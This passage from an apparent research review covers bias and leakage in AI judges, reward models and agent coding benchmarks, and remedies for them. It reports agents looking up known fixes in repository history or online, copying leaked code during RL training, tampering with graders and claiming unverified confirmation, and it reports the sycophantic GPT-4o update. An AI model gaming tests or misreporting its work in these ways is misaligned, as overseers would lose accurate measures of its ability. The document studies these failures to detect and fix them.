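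A judge's preference for familiar text is strictly rater bias rather than target leakage, because the judge reads both responses before choosing. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) similarly distinguishes family preference, a bias of the judge, from leakage, a fault in the experiment that occurs when overlapping judges both supply the training signal and measure the result. An apparent improvement may then disappear under an independent judge. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking language models, avoids family preference by never letting a judge score a model from its own vendor, but this does not remove errors common to all AI judges.

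### Newer judges

Newer judges still favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, and the difference was positive for all eight judges. The table shows four of them.

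| Judge | Average rank of its answers, all judges | Places higher in its own ranking | Rivals it ranked below itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked itself first, but the other judges usually agreed. Qwen's small effect could be noise, since a judge that ranks partly at random will move weak answers towards the middle. Noise cannot explain the results for the two GPT models, because their answers already ranked better than the average of 4.5.

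The results for GPT-5.6 Terra also show that absolute scores can hide a judge's bias toward its own answers. Compared with the other judges, it scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale but ranked them more than two places higher, evidently because it marked down other models' answers even more. A developer who built preference pairs from its rankings would still get labels biased in its favor.

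Showing the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on a subset of the questions. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study doesn't yet show how closely any judge's ranking matches expert opinion.

Yang and colleagues got more mixed results from 20 mostly older models. They used pairs of responses that two other AI judges had scored almost equally, and counted how often a model chose its own response in both presentation orders. They subtracted how often it consistently chose a given response when neither was its own. The resulting bias was +31 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat and −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 17 models with a statistically significant bias, eight favoured their own responses and nine favoured other models'.

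The subtraction accounts for judges that change their answer when the order of the responses changes, but not for a style that every judge favors. LongCat's responses might have won just as often with an unrelated judge. Having other models judge the same pairs would show whether this is true.

There is no good evidence that the effect shrinks as judges improve. Yang and colleagues found that models that were good at telling strong responses from weak ones could still be heavily biased. In three of the four model families Ansari and colleagues tested, the more capable model favoured itself more. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so their figures do not show a trend over time. A direct test would have older and newer judges evaluate the same responses.

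Another risk arises when an AI model writes the test for other judges. *RankJudge* (2026) is a benchmark of how well models judge conversations. When Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the generator of the test conversations, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh place and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third.

### When authorship sets the label

Some developers skip the judge and always mark the larger model's response as chosen. This is target leakage in the strict sense, as in the home repair company's 6,000 unjudged pairs. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive how well a single irrelevant feature then predicts the label:

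accuracy = ½ + ½ · |p − q|

Here p is the share of the larger model's responses that have the feature, and q is the share of the smaller model's. If the larger model uses headings in 70 per cent of its responses and the smaller one in 30 per cent, a rule that chooses the response with headings is right 70 per cent of the time. This includes guessing when both responses or neither have headings.

The cue varied between pairs of models. The chosen response was longer 82 per cent of the time when Qwen3-4B was paired with Qwen3-0.6B, but only 48 per cent of the time for two OLMo 2 models. Formatting could still be used to tell which model wrote a response. On school mathematics problems, a classifier that saw only features such as bold text separated chosen from rejected responses with an area under the curve of 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for another.

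Curci and colleagues then trained a small OLMo 2 model with DPO. A dataset with responses from many models and labels from an AI judge raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Datasets made from a single pair of models lowered it by an average of 0.1 points. The leak may not explain the whole difference, since the judge's labels may also have been more accurate.

To test the effect of using responses from more models, the researchers drew them from nine and set the labels by each model's benchmark results, again without a judge. Three of the four models trained on this data improved more than with responses from a single pair of models. For example, the average gain for Gemma 2 2B rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. The results were still well below those with the judge's labels.

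*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a more direct way to break the link between author and label. The stronger model writes the bad response by answering a slightly off-topic version of the prompt, and the weaker model writes the good response. If every pair were made this way, the author would still predict the label, but in reverse, so a dataset also needs pairs in which the stronger model wrote the good response.

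## Reports from deployed systems and public benchmarks

The cases below arose unplanned in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, public rankings of models, and coding benchmarks. They show that these problems occur in practice, but they are weaker evidence of how common the problems are, because companies choose which failures to publish. They also rarely establish a cause, because several things usually changed at once.

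The table asks the same four questions of each case and gives a verdict.

| Case | Intended target | What predicted the label or score | Legitimate? | Could the model control it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Answers that serve users over time | Agreement and flattery | Not for their own sake | Yes | Probably rater bias |
| Style in model rankings | Which model answers better | Length and formatting | For some prompts | Yes | Rater bias, real quality or both |
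| Llama 4 on Arena | Quality of the released model | Answers from a different version | No | No, Meta chose the version | Wrong model tested |
| SWE-bench Verified | Skill at fixing new bugs | Later fixes left in the repository | No | It could find them but not create them | Target leakage |
| Leaked solutions in training | Skill at writing code | Finished code left in the environment | No | It could find it but not create it | Target leakage |
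| Flawed graders | Code that people would accept | Passing the tests | Only as a proxy | Yes | Mismeasured target |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

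OpenAI's two accounts of the GPT‑4o update describe the role of user ratings differently. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and mentioned that it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models. In the second, published three days later, it wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on those ratings.

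Both statements can be true, because OpenAI may have first used the ratings in another way, such as to select training examples, and only later turned them into a reward. Neither account explains the earlier use. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, understood the second account to mean that the company had never added such a reward before, and he considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

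OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. It believes that the changes in this update together weakened its main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and the ratings signal scores it 2 points above. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the flattering answer ends up 0.7 points behind. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it ends up 0.2 points ahead, so training pushes the policy towards flattery even though neither signal's scores have changed.

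If users rate answers that agree with them higher, correct or not, this is rater bias rather than target leakage. Such a bias would fit the regression by Sharma and colleagues, in which agreement with the user was among the strongest predictors of preference.

The two accounts don't prove that the ratings caused the change. The update also altered how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI writes only that each change "may have played a part". It doesn't report a training run without the ratings, the weight they were given, or a measurement of how much more sycophantic the model became. A direct test would train the same model with and without the ratings, with nothing else changed, and count how often each version agrees with a user's false claim.

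The accounts are better evidence of why OpenAI missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. But the company's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward. If users rate flattery highly, both the training reward and the test result rise. Anthropic's check with two reward models trained on halves of one dataset had the same weakness.

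Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because users seemed to like it. A company has little reason to invent a mistake like this, so this part of its account is credible.

### How Arena adjusts for style

LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena or simply Arena, ranks models by users' votes between two answers. Its ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, with one strength score for each chatbot instead of one score for each response. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the same regression:

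P(A beats B) = σ( strength of A − strength of B + g · z )

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, and g is its effect, which the regression estimates from the votes. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the total tokens in both answers, before a final rescaling. A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. The other style features are the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists.

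To see what the adjustment does, suppose models A and B are compared 1,000 times, and let z be simply +1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter.

| | Comparisons | A wins |
|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 800 | 560 (70%) |
| A's answer is shorter | 200 | 100 (50%) |

A wins 66 per cent of the time overall. The log-odds of a win are 0.85 when A's answer is longer (first row) and 0 when it is shorter (second row). The regression therefore estimates A's lead in strength and the effect of length at 0.42 each, since the two add in the first row and cancel in the second. With the length term set to zero, A's predicted win rate is σ(0.42), or 60 per cent, so the adjustment attributes 6 of A's 16 points above an even split to length.

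On the real votes, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect of the four style features.

Unlike Movva and colleagues' regression, Arena's accounts for which model wrote each answer. The small effect of formatting in Arena's regression therefore suggests that Movva and colleagues found a 19-point advantage for Markdown partly because better models use it more, although the two studies measured formatting differently.

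### Whether readers want the style

Many readers may want long, well-formatted answers. If a ranking is meant to show which chatbot people like best, removing the effect of style makes it less accurate. Li and colleagues accept that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. Arena offered the adjusted ranking alongside the original.

The adjustment also doesn't distinguish padding from content. In the example, A's longer answers might have won because they reminded people to turn off the water. The votes and the adjusted figure of 60 per cent would be the same, but the regression would have removed a real advantage. Li and colleagues note that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. They describe their analysis as observational and would like to run randomised trials. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which extends the method to emoji and positive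 tone, has the same limitation.

People don't always vote for what they would want on reflection. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people and language models judge answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. If a reader chose the longer answer without noticing an error in it, that choice doesn't show a considered preference for style.

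The adjusted score is best read as a prediction of which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. The adjustment doesn't change Arena's votes, so a developer who trains a reward model on them still has to deal with any preference for length they contain.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval uses an AI judge instead of voters. Dubois and colleagues added its length correction in 2024. They fit a logistic regression that includes the chatbot, the difference in length and the difficulty of each prompt, and use it to predict the win rate for answers of equal length. The length term levels off, so extra length adds little once an answer is already much longer than its rival.

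"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tested its length correction by prompting a GPT-4 model to answer concisely, as usual or in detail. The model's raw win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 per cent across these prompts. The corrected rate ranged from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent, so the correction removed most of the instruction's effect. This is stronger evidence than a re-analysis of existing votes because the experiment varied verbosity directly. Concise answers might still have lost a little because they left out something useful.

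The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's voters also favour longer answers, so the correlation may have risen because the AI judge's preference for length was stronger than theirs.

Even after correcting for length, an AI judge may not measure other qualities well. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared AI judges' preferences with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation.

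### Llama 4's entry on Arena

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put the model in second place. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and that people could not download. Its answers tended to be long and full of emoji. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a different version. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it placed around 32nd.

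The votes were genuine judgments of the answers people saw, so they contained no leaked label. The mistake was to treat one model's score as evidence about another model. In Kapoor and Narayanan's terms, this is closest to a test set from the wrong distribution.

Arena's style control moved the experimental version only from second to fifth place, so the features that Arena measured explain little of the gap between second and 32nd. Arena did not measure tone or emoji, which may explain some of the rest, but Meta may also have changed more than style. Rewriting the experimental version's answers in a plain style and asking users to vote again would help separate these explanations.

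### Later fixes in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from public Python projects. An agent receives a copy of the project and a description of the bug, edits the code, and passes if the project's tests then succeed. Programmers have already fixed all of these bugs.

In September 2025 Jacob Kahn reported on the benchmark's public issue tracker that the copies of a project given to agents could contain its later history, including the fix, and that some agents had found it. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) use this case in *Hodoscope* to show how easily a reviewer can miss such behaviour. They showed one of these actions to Claude Opus 4.6, which described it as routine and identified the problem only after it was given Kahn's report.

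This is target leakage in the strict sense, the same fault the jewellery model had. The test based on time works well here because a programmer may legitimately study a project's past, but when a new bug appears, nobody has written the fix yet.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found several issue descriptions in SWE-bench Verified that explain the fix, some of which name the files to change. These tasks are nearly trivial, but using the description is arguably legitimate because a programmer would have had it too.

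### The size of the effect

Members of the SWE-bench team said in 2025 that the fault had affected only a small fraction of runs, though the effect on an individual model could be larger. According to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the developers of that model first reported 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, then corrected it to 76.2 per cent after rerunning the evaluation without the leak. The difference is 26 of the 500 problems, and some of it could be ordinary variation between runs.

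Related benchmarks had the same fault. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) measured its effect on SWE-bench Pro, and *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) measured it on SWE-bench Multilingual, both by running the same models with and without the later history. Zhong and colleagues found the leak in Commit0, in which agents rewrite code removed from a project.

| Benchmark | Model | Change after removing the leak (points) |
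|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | −6.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | −3.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.7 | −8.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Kimi 2.6 | −5.0 |
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5 | −31.2 |
| Commit0 | GPT-5.2-Codex | −12.5 |

The drops on Commit0 are large, but the benchmark probably has only 16 tasks, since the published scores are all multiples of one sixteenth. A drop of 12.5 points would then be two tasks. MiniMax-M2.5's drop would be five of the eight tasks it had passed, which is harder to attribute to chance. On SWE-bench Multilingual, none of the eight models tested scored higher after the repair. If the leak had made no difference, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

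The effect also depends on how much an agent explores the project. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, two Qwen models told to inspect the project's history scored 17 and 21 points higher with the leak than without it. A benchmark with a leak therefore partly measures how much an agent explores, which the wording of the instructions can change.

### The repair and what it leaves open

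The SWE-bench team removed the later history from the copies it distributes and made further corrections in early 2026. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes an independent evaluation that removes the later history and also blocks access to the internet, where the same fixes are public.

Blocking internet access seems to matter more than hiding the project's history. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Naman Jain of Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had an AI model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The agent had found the fix online in 57 per cent of them and in the project's history in 9 per cent. Cursor's copies of the benchmark dated from before the repair, so correcting a benchmark does not help until its users update their copies.

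Of the runs that passed, 63 per cent had used a known fix. Blocking access to both the history and the internet lowered the score from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. If the agent had needed the known fix every time it used one, the score would have fallen by about 55 points instead of 14. The agent could probably have solved about three quarters of those problems without the known fix, so the share of runs that exploit a leak can be much larger than the leak's effect on the score.

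Some of the 14 points may not be due to the leak, because an agent without internet access also loses documentation that it could legitimately use. Results also differ between test setups. Jain found a change of less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, while *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports a change of almost seven points on the same benchmark from removing the history alone.

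Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it promotes its own benchmark built from private code. But Cursor's Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent, and a company is unlikely to exaggerate a drop in its own model's score.

Neither repair removes contamination. Public projects are common training data, so a model may have memorised some of the fixes before it was tested. Only new or private bugs avoid this problem.

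### Leaked answers during training

Leaks inflate benchmark scores, and in a training environment they can also change the model, because reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common. *Maco-RL* (November 2026), a report on training agents with reinforcement learning, describes early training runs in which the models found finished versions of the code they were supposed to write and copied them to earn the reward. The models did the same in some of the tests.

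The developers removed the finished code and the history that contained fixes. They also isolated and restored the test files so an agent could not raise its score by changing them. They do not report how often the copying occurred or compare the results with training in a clean environment. The report therefore shows that models exploited leaks during training, but not that training made them do it more.

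The company Poolside writes in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that all four agent benchmarks it used were also open to this kind of lookup. It repaired the history leaks, checked its results with an AI judge and by hand, and found no significant reward hacking. This is reassuring, but Poolside built the judge to detect specific, known strategies, and Claude Opus 4.6's mistake with the SWE-bench case shows that an AI judge can miss a strategy that nobody has described to it.

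Newer models may be more inclined to look up answers. In Jain's tests on SWE-bench Multilingual, blocking access to the repository history and the internet lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than one point and Claude Opus 4.8's by about nine, both at their highest effort settings. OpenAI's models did not show the same increase: GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points and GPT-5.5 lost 3.4. Training that rewarded looking up answers could explain the increase for Claude, but so could greater skill at searching. Agents often exploited planted leaks in BaitBench, but it tested only finished models, so its results can't show whether training caused the behavior. A developer could test this by training one copy of a model with leaked solutions and one without, then comparing how often each looks for known answers in new environments.

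### Flawed graders

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes agents that look up a known fix from agents that tamper with the program that grades them. A copied fix works, so the grader is right to pass it, but the pass is weak evidence of the agent's skill. If an agent tampers with the grader, its code may pass without working, and removing leaked answers does not prevent this.

A grader can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with it. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Unlike human programmers, the agents had no chance to revise their code after feedback, so METR does not conclude that they were incapable of acceptable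 work.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required one particular implementation and so rejected correct solutions. These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had struggled with. But the audit found serious faults in 82 problems, so at least 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500 are faulty.

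These are mismeasured targets, as when hurried raters prefer longer answers. Passing the tests is a proxy for writing code that people would accept, and a policy trained on that proxy learns to pass the tests. Better tests or human review would help, but removing the project's history would not.

Reports that count "cheating" don't always separate these problems. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses the broader term "unearned pass" and reserves "reward hacking" for confirmed cases, such as an agent that copied the exact test file it was supposed to write. In another case, an agent wrote working tests but put them in the wrong file, which the paper treats as a problem with the task's specification or grader. In a third, an agent said that an article confirmed its answer, but it had retrieved only the introduction. It had probably made up the confirmation,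 but it had not found a leaked answer or altered the grader.

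## Trials of remedies

Developers can try to make a reward model rely less on shortcuts by changing its training data, its training objective or the finished model. The simplest change to the data is to delete pairs until a feature no longer predicts the label. When Singhal and colleagues balanced lengths this way, however, accuracy on WebGPT fell almost to chance. Most newer methods keep the original pairs and add to them, relabel them or reweight them.

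### How a tie lowers the weight on length

A tie is a pair of responses of equal quality that differ in spurious features. Moya and colleagues add ties to the training data and randomly label one response in each tie as "chosen". A model can still learn from random labels because the logistic loss corrects a confident wrong prediction more strongly than it reinforces a confident right one.

Suppose a reward model gives length a weight of 0.5, and two equally good answers differ in length by 2 standardised units. The longer answer then scores 1 point higher. The table shows the loss under each label and how much one training step, with a step size of 1, would change the weights.

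| Label | Loss | Change in length weight | Change in quality weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer chosen | 0.31 | +0.54 | 0 |
| Shorter answer chosen | 1.31 | −1.46 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 0.81 | −0.46 | 0 |

Each weight changes in proportion to the difference in its feature between the two answers. The answers do not differ in quality, so the quality weight stays the same. The length weight falls on average until it reaches zero, where the two possible labels would change it by equal amounts in opposite directions. A negative length weight would rise to zero in the same way. If the developer always marked the longer answer as chosen, the length weight would grow instead.

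Ordinary pairs still push the length weight up when length helps to predict their labels, so adding ties reduces the weight but doesn't bring it to zero. In the bottom row of the earlier two-feature table, quality and length each had a weight of 0.27. If half the training data are ties whose responses differ in length as much as those in ordinary pairs, the same equations give 0.34 for quality and 0.11 for length. If the responses in the ties differ twice as much in length, the weights are 0.38 and 0.04. The quality weight rises because the model now uses quality to predict some of what it had predicted from length.

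In simulations with linear models, ties reduced the weights on spurious features by about as much as Moya and colleagues' theory predicts. The small neural network's accuracy on reversed correlations, which had stayed at about 25 per cent, rose to about 70 per cent with ties. The researchers also used DPO to train a language model to choose between invented hotels. Only price, distance and rating affected a hotel's true value, but five other facts, such as lobby size and number of employees, correlated with it in training.

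| Test pairs | Ordinary DPO | DPO with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlations as in training | 92.25% | 92.40% |
| Correlations suppressed | 74.00% | 82.85% |
| Correlations reversed | 64.20% | 86.70% |

The ties greatly reduced the damage from the reversal and did not hurt performance on ordinary data. However, a model that ignored all five irrelevant facts should do about equally well in every row. Oddly, suppressing the correlations now hurts more than reversing them, so the test sets may differ in some other way.

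### Where to find ties

The researchers had a formula for each hotel's value, so they knew which hotels were nearly equal. Nobody has such a formula for chatbot answers, so Moya and colleagues suggest editing a known spurious feature, editing several suspected ones, or using responses to other prompts.

In 2024, *RRM* used responses written for other prompts. In the home repair dataset, it would pair a question about a dripping tap with one answer about floorboards and another about tiles. Neither answers the question, so the method treats them as a tie with a target probability of one half, which has the same average effect as a random label. It also adds pairs in which a response written for the prompt is preferred to one written for a different prompt. The developer doesn't need to name a spurious feature, because two unrelated answers usually differ in many of them.

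The evidence suggests that the benefit of *RRM* extends beyond pairs in which both answers are irrelevant, although a large network could learn to disregard length only in those pairs and keep rewarding it otherwise. Policies trained with *RRM*'s reward model had higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used an *RRM*-based procedure to train five existing reward models further, and average accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points on each of three tests of bias.

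*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents Crome, a causal method that combines ties with pairs that differ in a known aspect of quality. A language model lists what makes an answer good, then rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of those respects. For the tap question, it might delete the instruction to turn off the water. The rewrite is preferred in some pairs and rejected in others, so traces of rewriting do not reveal the label, unlike in the work of Bharadwaj and colleagues, who edited only rejected responses. The method still depends on the language model's criteria for a good answer.

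### Choosing the most useful ties

Training takes more compute when many ties are added, and some of them have very little effect. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues show that a tie's effect depends on how differently the reward model currently scores its two responses. A tie has no effect if the scores are equal. For a given difference in length, a tie with a score gap of 2 points changes the length weight about eight times as much as one with a gap of 0.2.

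Their simplest selection method has four steps:

1. Train a model on the ordinary pairs.
2. Make candidate ties by changing the spurious features of chosen responses.
3. Score both versions and keep the ties with the largest gaps.
4. Label those ties at random and train a new model on them together with the ordinary pairs.

The researchers tested this on hotel data and on safety data to which they had added emoji. In the emoji data, the safe response was always the better one. It usually had more emoji than the other response in training, but fewer in the test. The table shows accuracy with the correlations reversed.

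| Task | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties | Selected ties needed to beat 750 random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% | 300 |
| Emoji | 59.3% | 68.4% | 500 |

A more compute-intensive selection method, which also estimates how the rest of the model would adjust to each tie, did no better on hotels and worse on emoji.

Selecting ties by score gap could make the reward model worse when used on real answers. In both tasks, the edits could not change which response was better. But if a developer shortens a repair answer and accidentally removes a safety step, a good reward model will correctly score the two versions far apart. The method would then select this false tie ahead of the real ones, and training on it would teach the model to ignore the missing step. Moya and colleagues leave the problem of constructing reliable ties to future work.

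### Reversing labels that reflect only style

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, use ties already in the data. They wanted language models to recall facts learned from a set of documents. In each training pair, the chosen response was a reference answer and the rejected response was the model's own answer to the same question. An answer's source therefore predicts its label in every pair, which is target leakage in the strict sense.

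The model wrote the rejected responses itself, and about two thirds of them were factually correct in one dataset and 85 per cent in another. Ordinary DPO makes these correct answers less likely because their style differs from that of the reference answers.

Yamamoto and Kawahara have an AI judge check each rejected response. If it is wrong, the label stays as it is. If it is correct, they reverse the label and give the pair a smaller weight. With a share p of wrong responses, this weight is p/(1 − p). Suppose two of five rejected responses are wrong. The weight is then 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, and the total push towards the reference style is

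2 × 1 − 3 × ⅔ = 0

The model still learns which facts are right from the two pairs with a real factual difference. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair.

The researchers tested the method on QuALITY, which has multiple-choice questions about long texts, and AToKE, which has questions about facts that have changed over time.

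| Training | QuALITY | AToKE |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 56.2% | 88.5% |
| Followed by ordinary DPO | 56.5% | 73.8% |
| Followed by style-debiased DPO | 59.2% | 98.2% |

For QuALITY, the table gives the best point in each training run, as measured on the test questions, so the DPO figures are somewhat too high. The new method was still at 58.0 per cent at the end of training. The AToKE results come from a single run, but the difference between the two forms of DPO is very large, and the pattern was the same with two other language models.

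Reversing the labels seems to have mattered, because training only on pairs with a wrong rejected response reached just 55.8 per cent on QuALITY. But the method also led the model to state the relevant facts before choosing an option, in answers of about 200 words, and this could itself have improved accuracy. A rival method that corrects only for length reached 57.3 per cent with answers of about two words. Neither test measured reward hacking.

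### Relabelling unsafe choices

Movva and colleagues reversed labels because their audit had found that LMArena users usually voted against refusals, including correct refusals of harmful requests. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the result. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent; random guessing would score 25. Overall accuracy on the other parts stayed within the original model's margin of error.

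The size of the gain is hard to interpret because refusal phrases strongly predict the chosen response in that part of the benchmark, so a reward model that had learned to favour all refusals would also improve. Testing the reward model on harmless requests that sound dangerous would show whether it had learned to distinguish them from harmful ones. Movva and colleagues did not train a policy on the relabelled data.

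### Separating or penalising features during training

Other methods keep the pairs and labels and change what the reward model learns from them. ODIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model two outputs. Training makes one output correlate with length and keeps the other uncorrelated with it, while their sum predicts the preference labels. The developer then discards the length output and trains the policy on the other. Zhang and colleagues' two-output model applies the same idea to bold text and lists.

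Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, extend this to several features at once. Their program measures each response's length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy. Training then adds two terms to the usual loss:

- **A similarity term.** If two responses have similar shortcut features, the model needs a larger score difference to achieve the same loss, so it learns more from such pairs.
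- **A correlation penalty.** The loss rises with the squared correlation between the scores and each feature.

The similarity term probably has little effect. Its weight never exceeds 0.1, so when the model is undecided about a pair, identical shortcut features increase the pair's effect on training by only about 5 per cent compared with very different ones. The correlation penalty looks more important, and the resulting model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy.

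GPT-4o also rated creativity and helpfulness, and Ye and colleagues included both ratings among the features to decorrelate. The penalty was small enough for the model to remain accurate, and it scored 87.8 per cent on RewardBench against 83.6 per cent for an ordinary model of the same size. But a reward model is usually supposed to measure helpfulness, so a stronger penalty would work against the purpose of the training.

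The model did less well on RM-Bench, where it was right only 46.9 per cent of the time when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. Several ordinary reward models did better. Removing the overall correlation with length and tone had evidently not made it reliable on individual pairs. Ye and colleagues also trained policies on its scores, and these had higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with answers of moderate length.

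Information-bottleneck reward models compress their internal representation of a response and keep mainly what helps predict the label. This can remove irrelevant detail, but such a model would also keep a shortcut that predicts the label well. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* therefore adds a penalty on information about particular features, such as length, which the developer has to name.

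### Giving suspicious pairs less weight

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts how much the model learns from each pair. Before training, simple rules produce versions of each chosen response with plainer formatting, fewer filler words or a more neutral tone. During training, the method measures how much these changes affect the chosen response's lead over the rejected one.

Suppose the chosen response leads the rejected one by 0.6 points, and the lead falls to 0.2 when a rule removes the formatting. The change is 0.4, so the pair gets a weight of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 at that step. The weight drops further if the rejected response overtakes the chosen one, but never below 0.1. The model doesn't train on the edited responses, which are used only as a test.

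| Reward model | Style favours the right answer | Style favours the wrong answer | All RM-Bench pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 74.2% |

The timing of the check mattered a great deal. When the researchers calculated the weights once, before training, the smaller model's overall accuracy fell to 66.4 per cent, worse than with no weights. An untrained reward model has not learned any shortcuts, so its reactions are of little use for predicting which pairs will teach them. This result also makes it unlikely that the gain comes simply from learning less from some pairs.

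The method treats any change in score caused by formatting as a possible fault, though some formatting is useful. If a rule merges numbered repair steps into one paragraph, a good reward model might lower the score. The study tested only reward models and did not train a policy on them.

### Editing a finished reward model

Retraining is expensive, so some researchers edit a reward model after training. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, a type of network that Movva and colleagues used to find features in preference data. In *SteerRM*, the autoencoder represents the reward model's internal activity as a short list of active features.

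In one study, researchers generated 500 responses with Markdown formatting and made copies with the same words but no formatting. They then looked for internal features that were consistently more active on the formatted versions, picked the top ten, and set them to zero whenever the model scored a response. They tested six reward models on RM-Bench, including one from the Tulu family.

| Model | Style favours the right answer | Same style | Style favours the wrong answer |
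|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six, original | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Average of six, edited | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Tulu, original | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% |
| Tulu, edited | 86.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% |
| Tulu, with features found in another model | 54.2% | 63.4% | 62.3% |

A model that ignored style would be equally accurate in all three columns. The edit reduced the average gap between the first and last columns from about 42 to 30 points, so most of the gap remained. Some of the remaining gap is probably due to length, which also differs between RM-Bench's styles but was not a target of the edit.

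The last row shows the risk of using one model's features to edit another. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points even when both answers had the same style, so the edit must have removed something that the model used to judge content. After the edit, the model was also more accurate when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style than when the right one did, so the edit had reversed the original bias.

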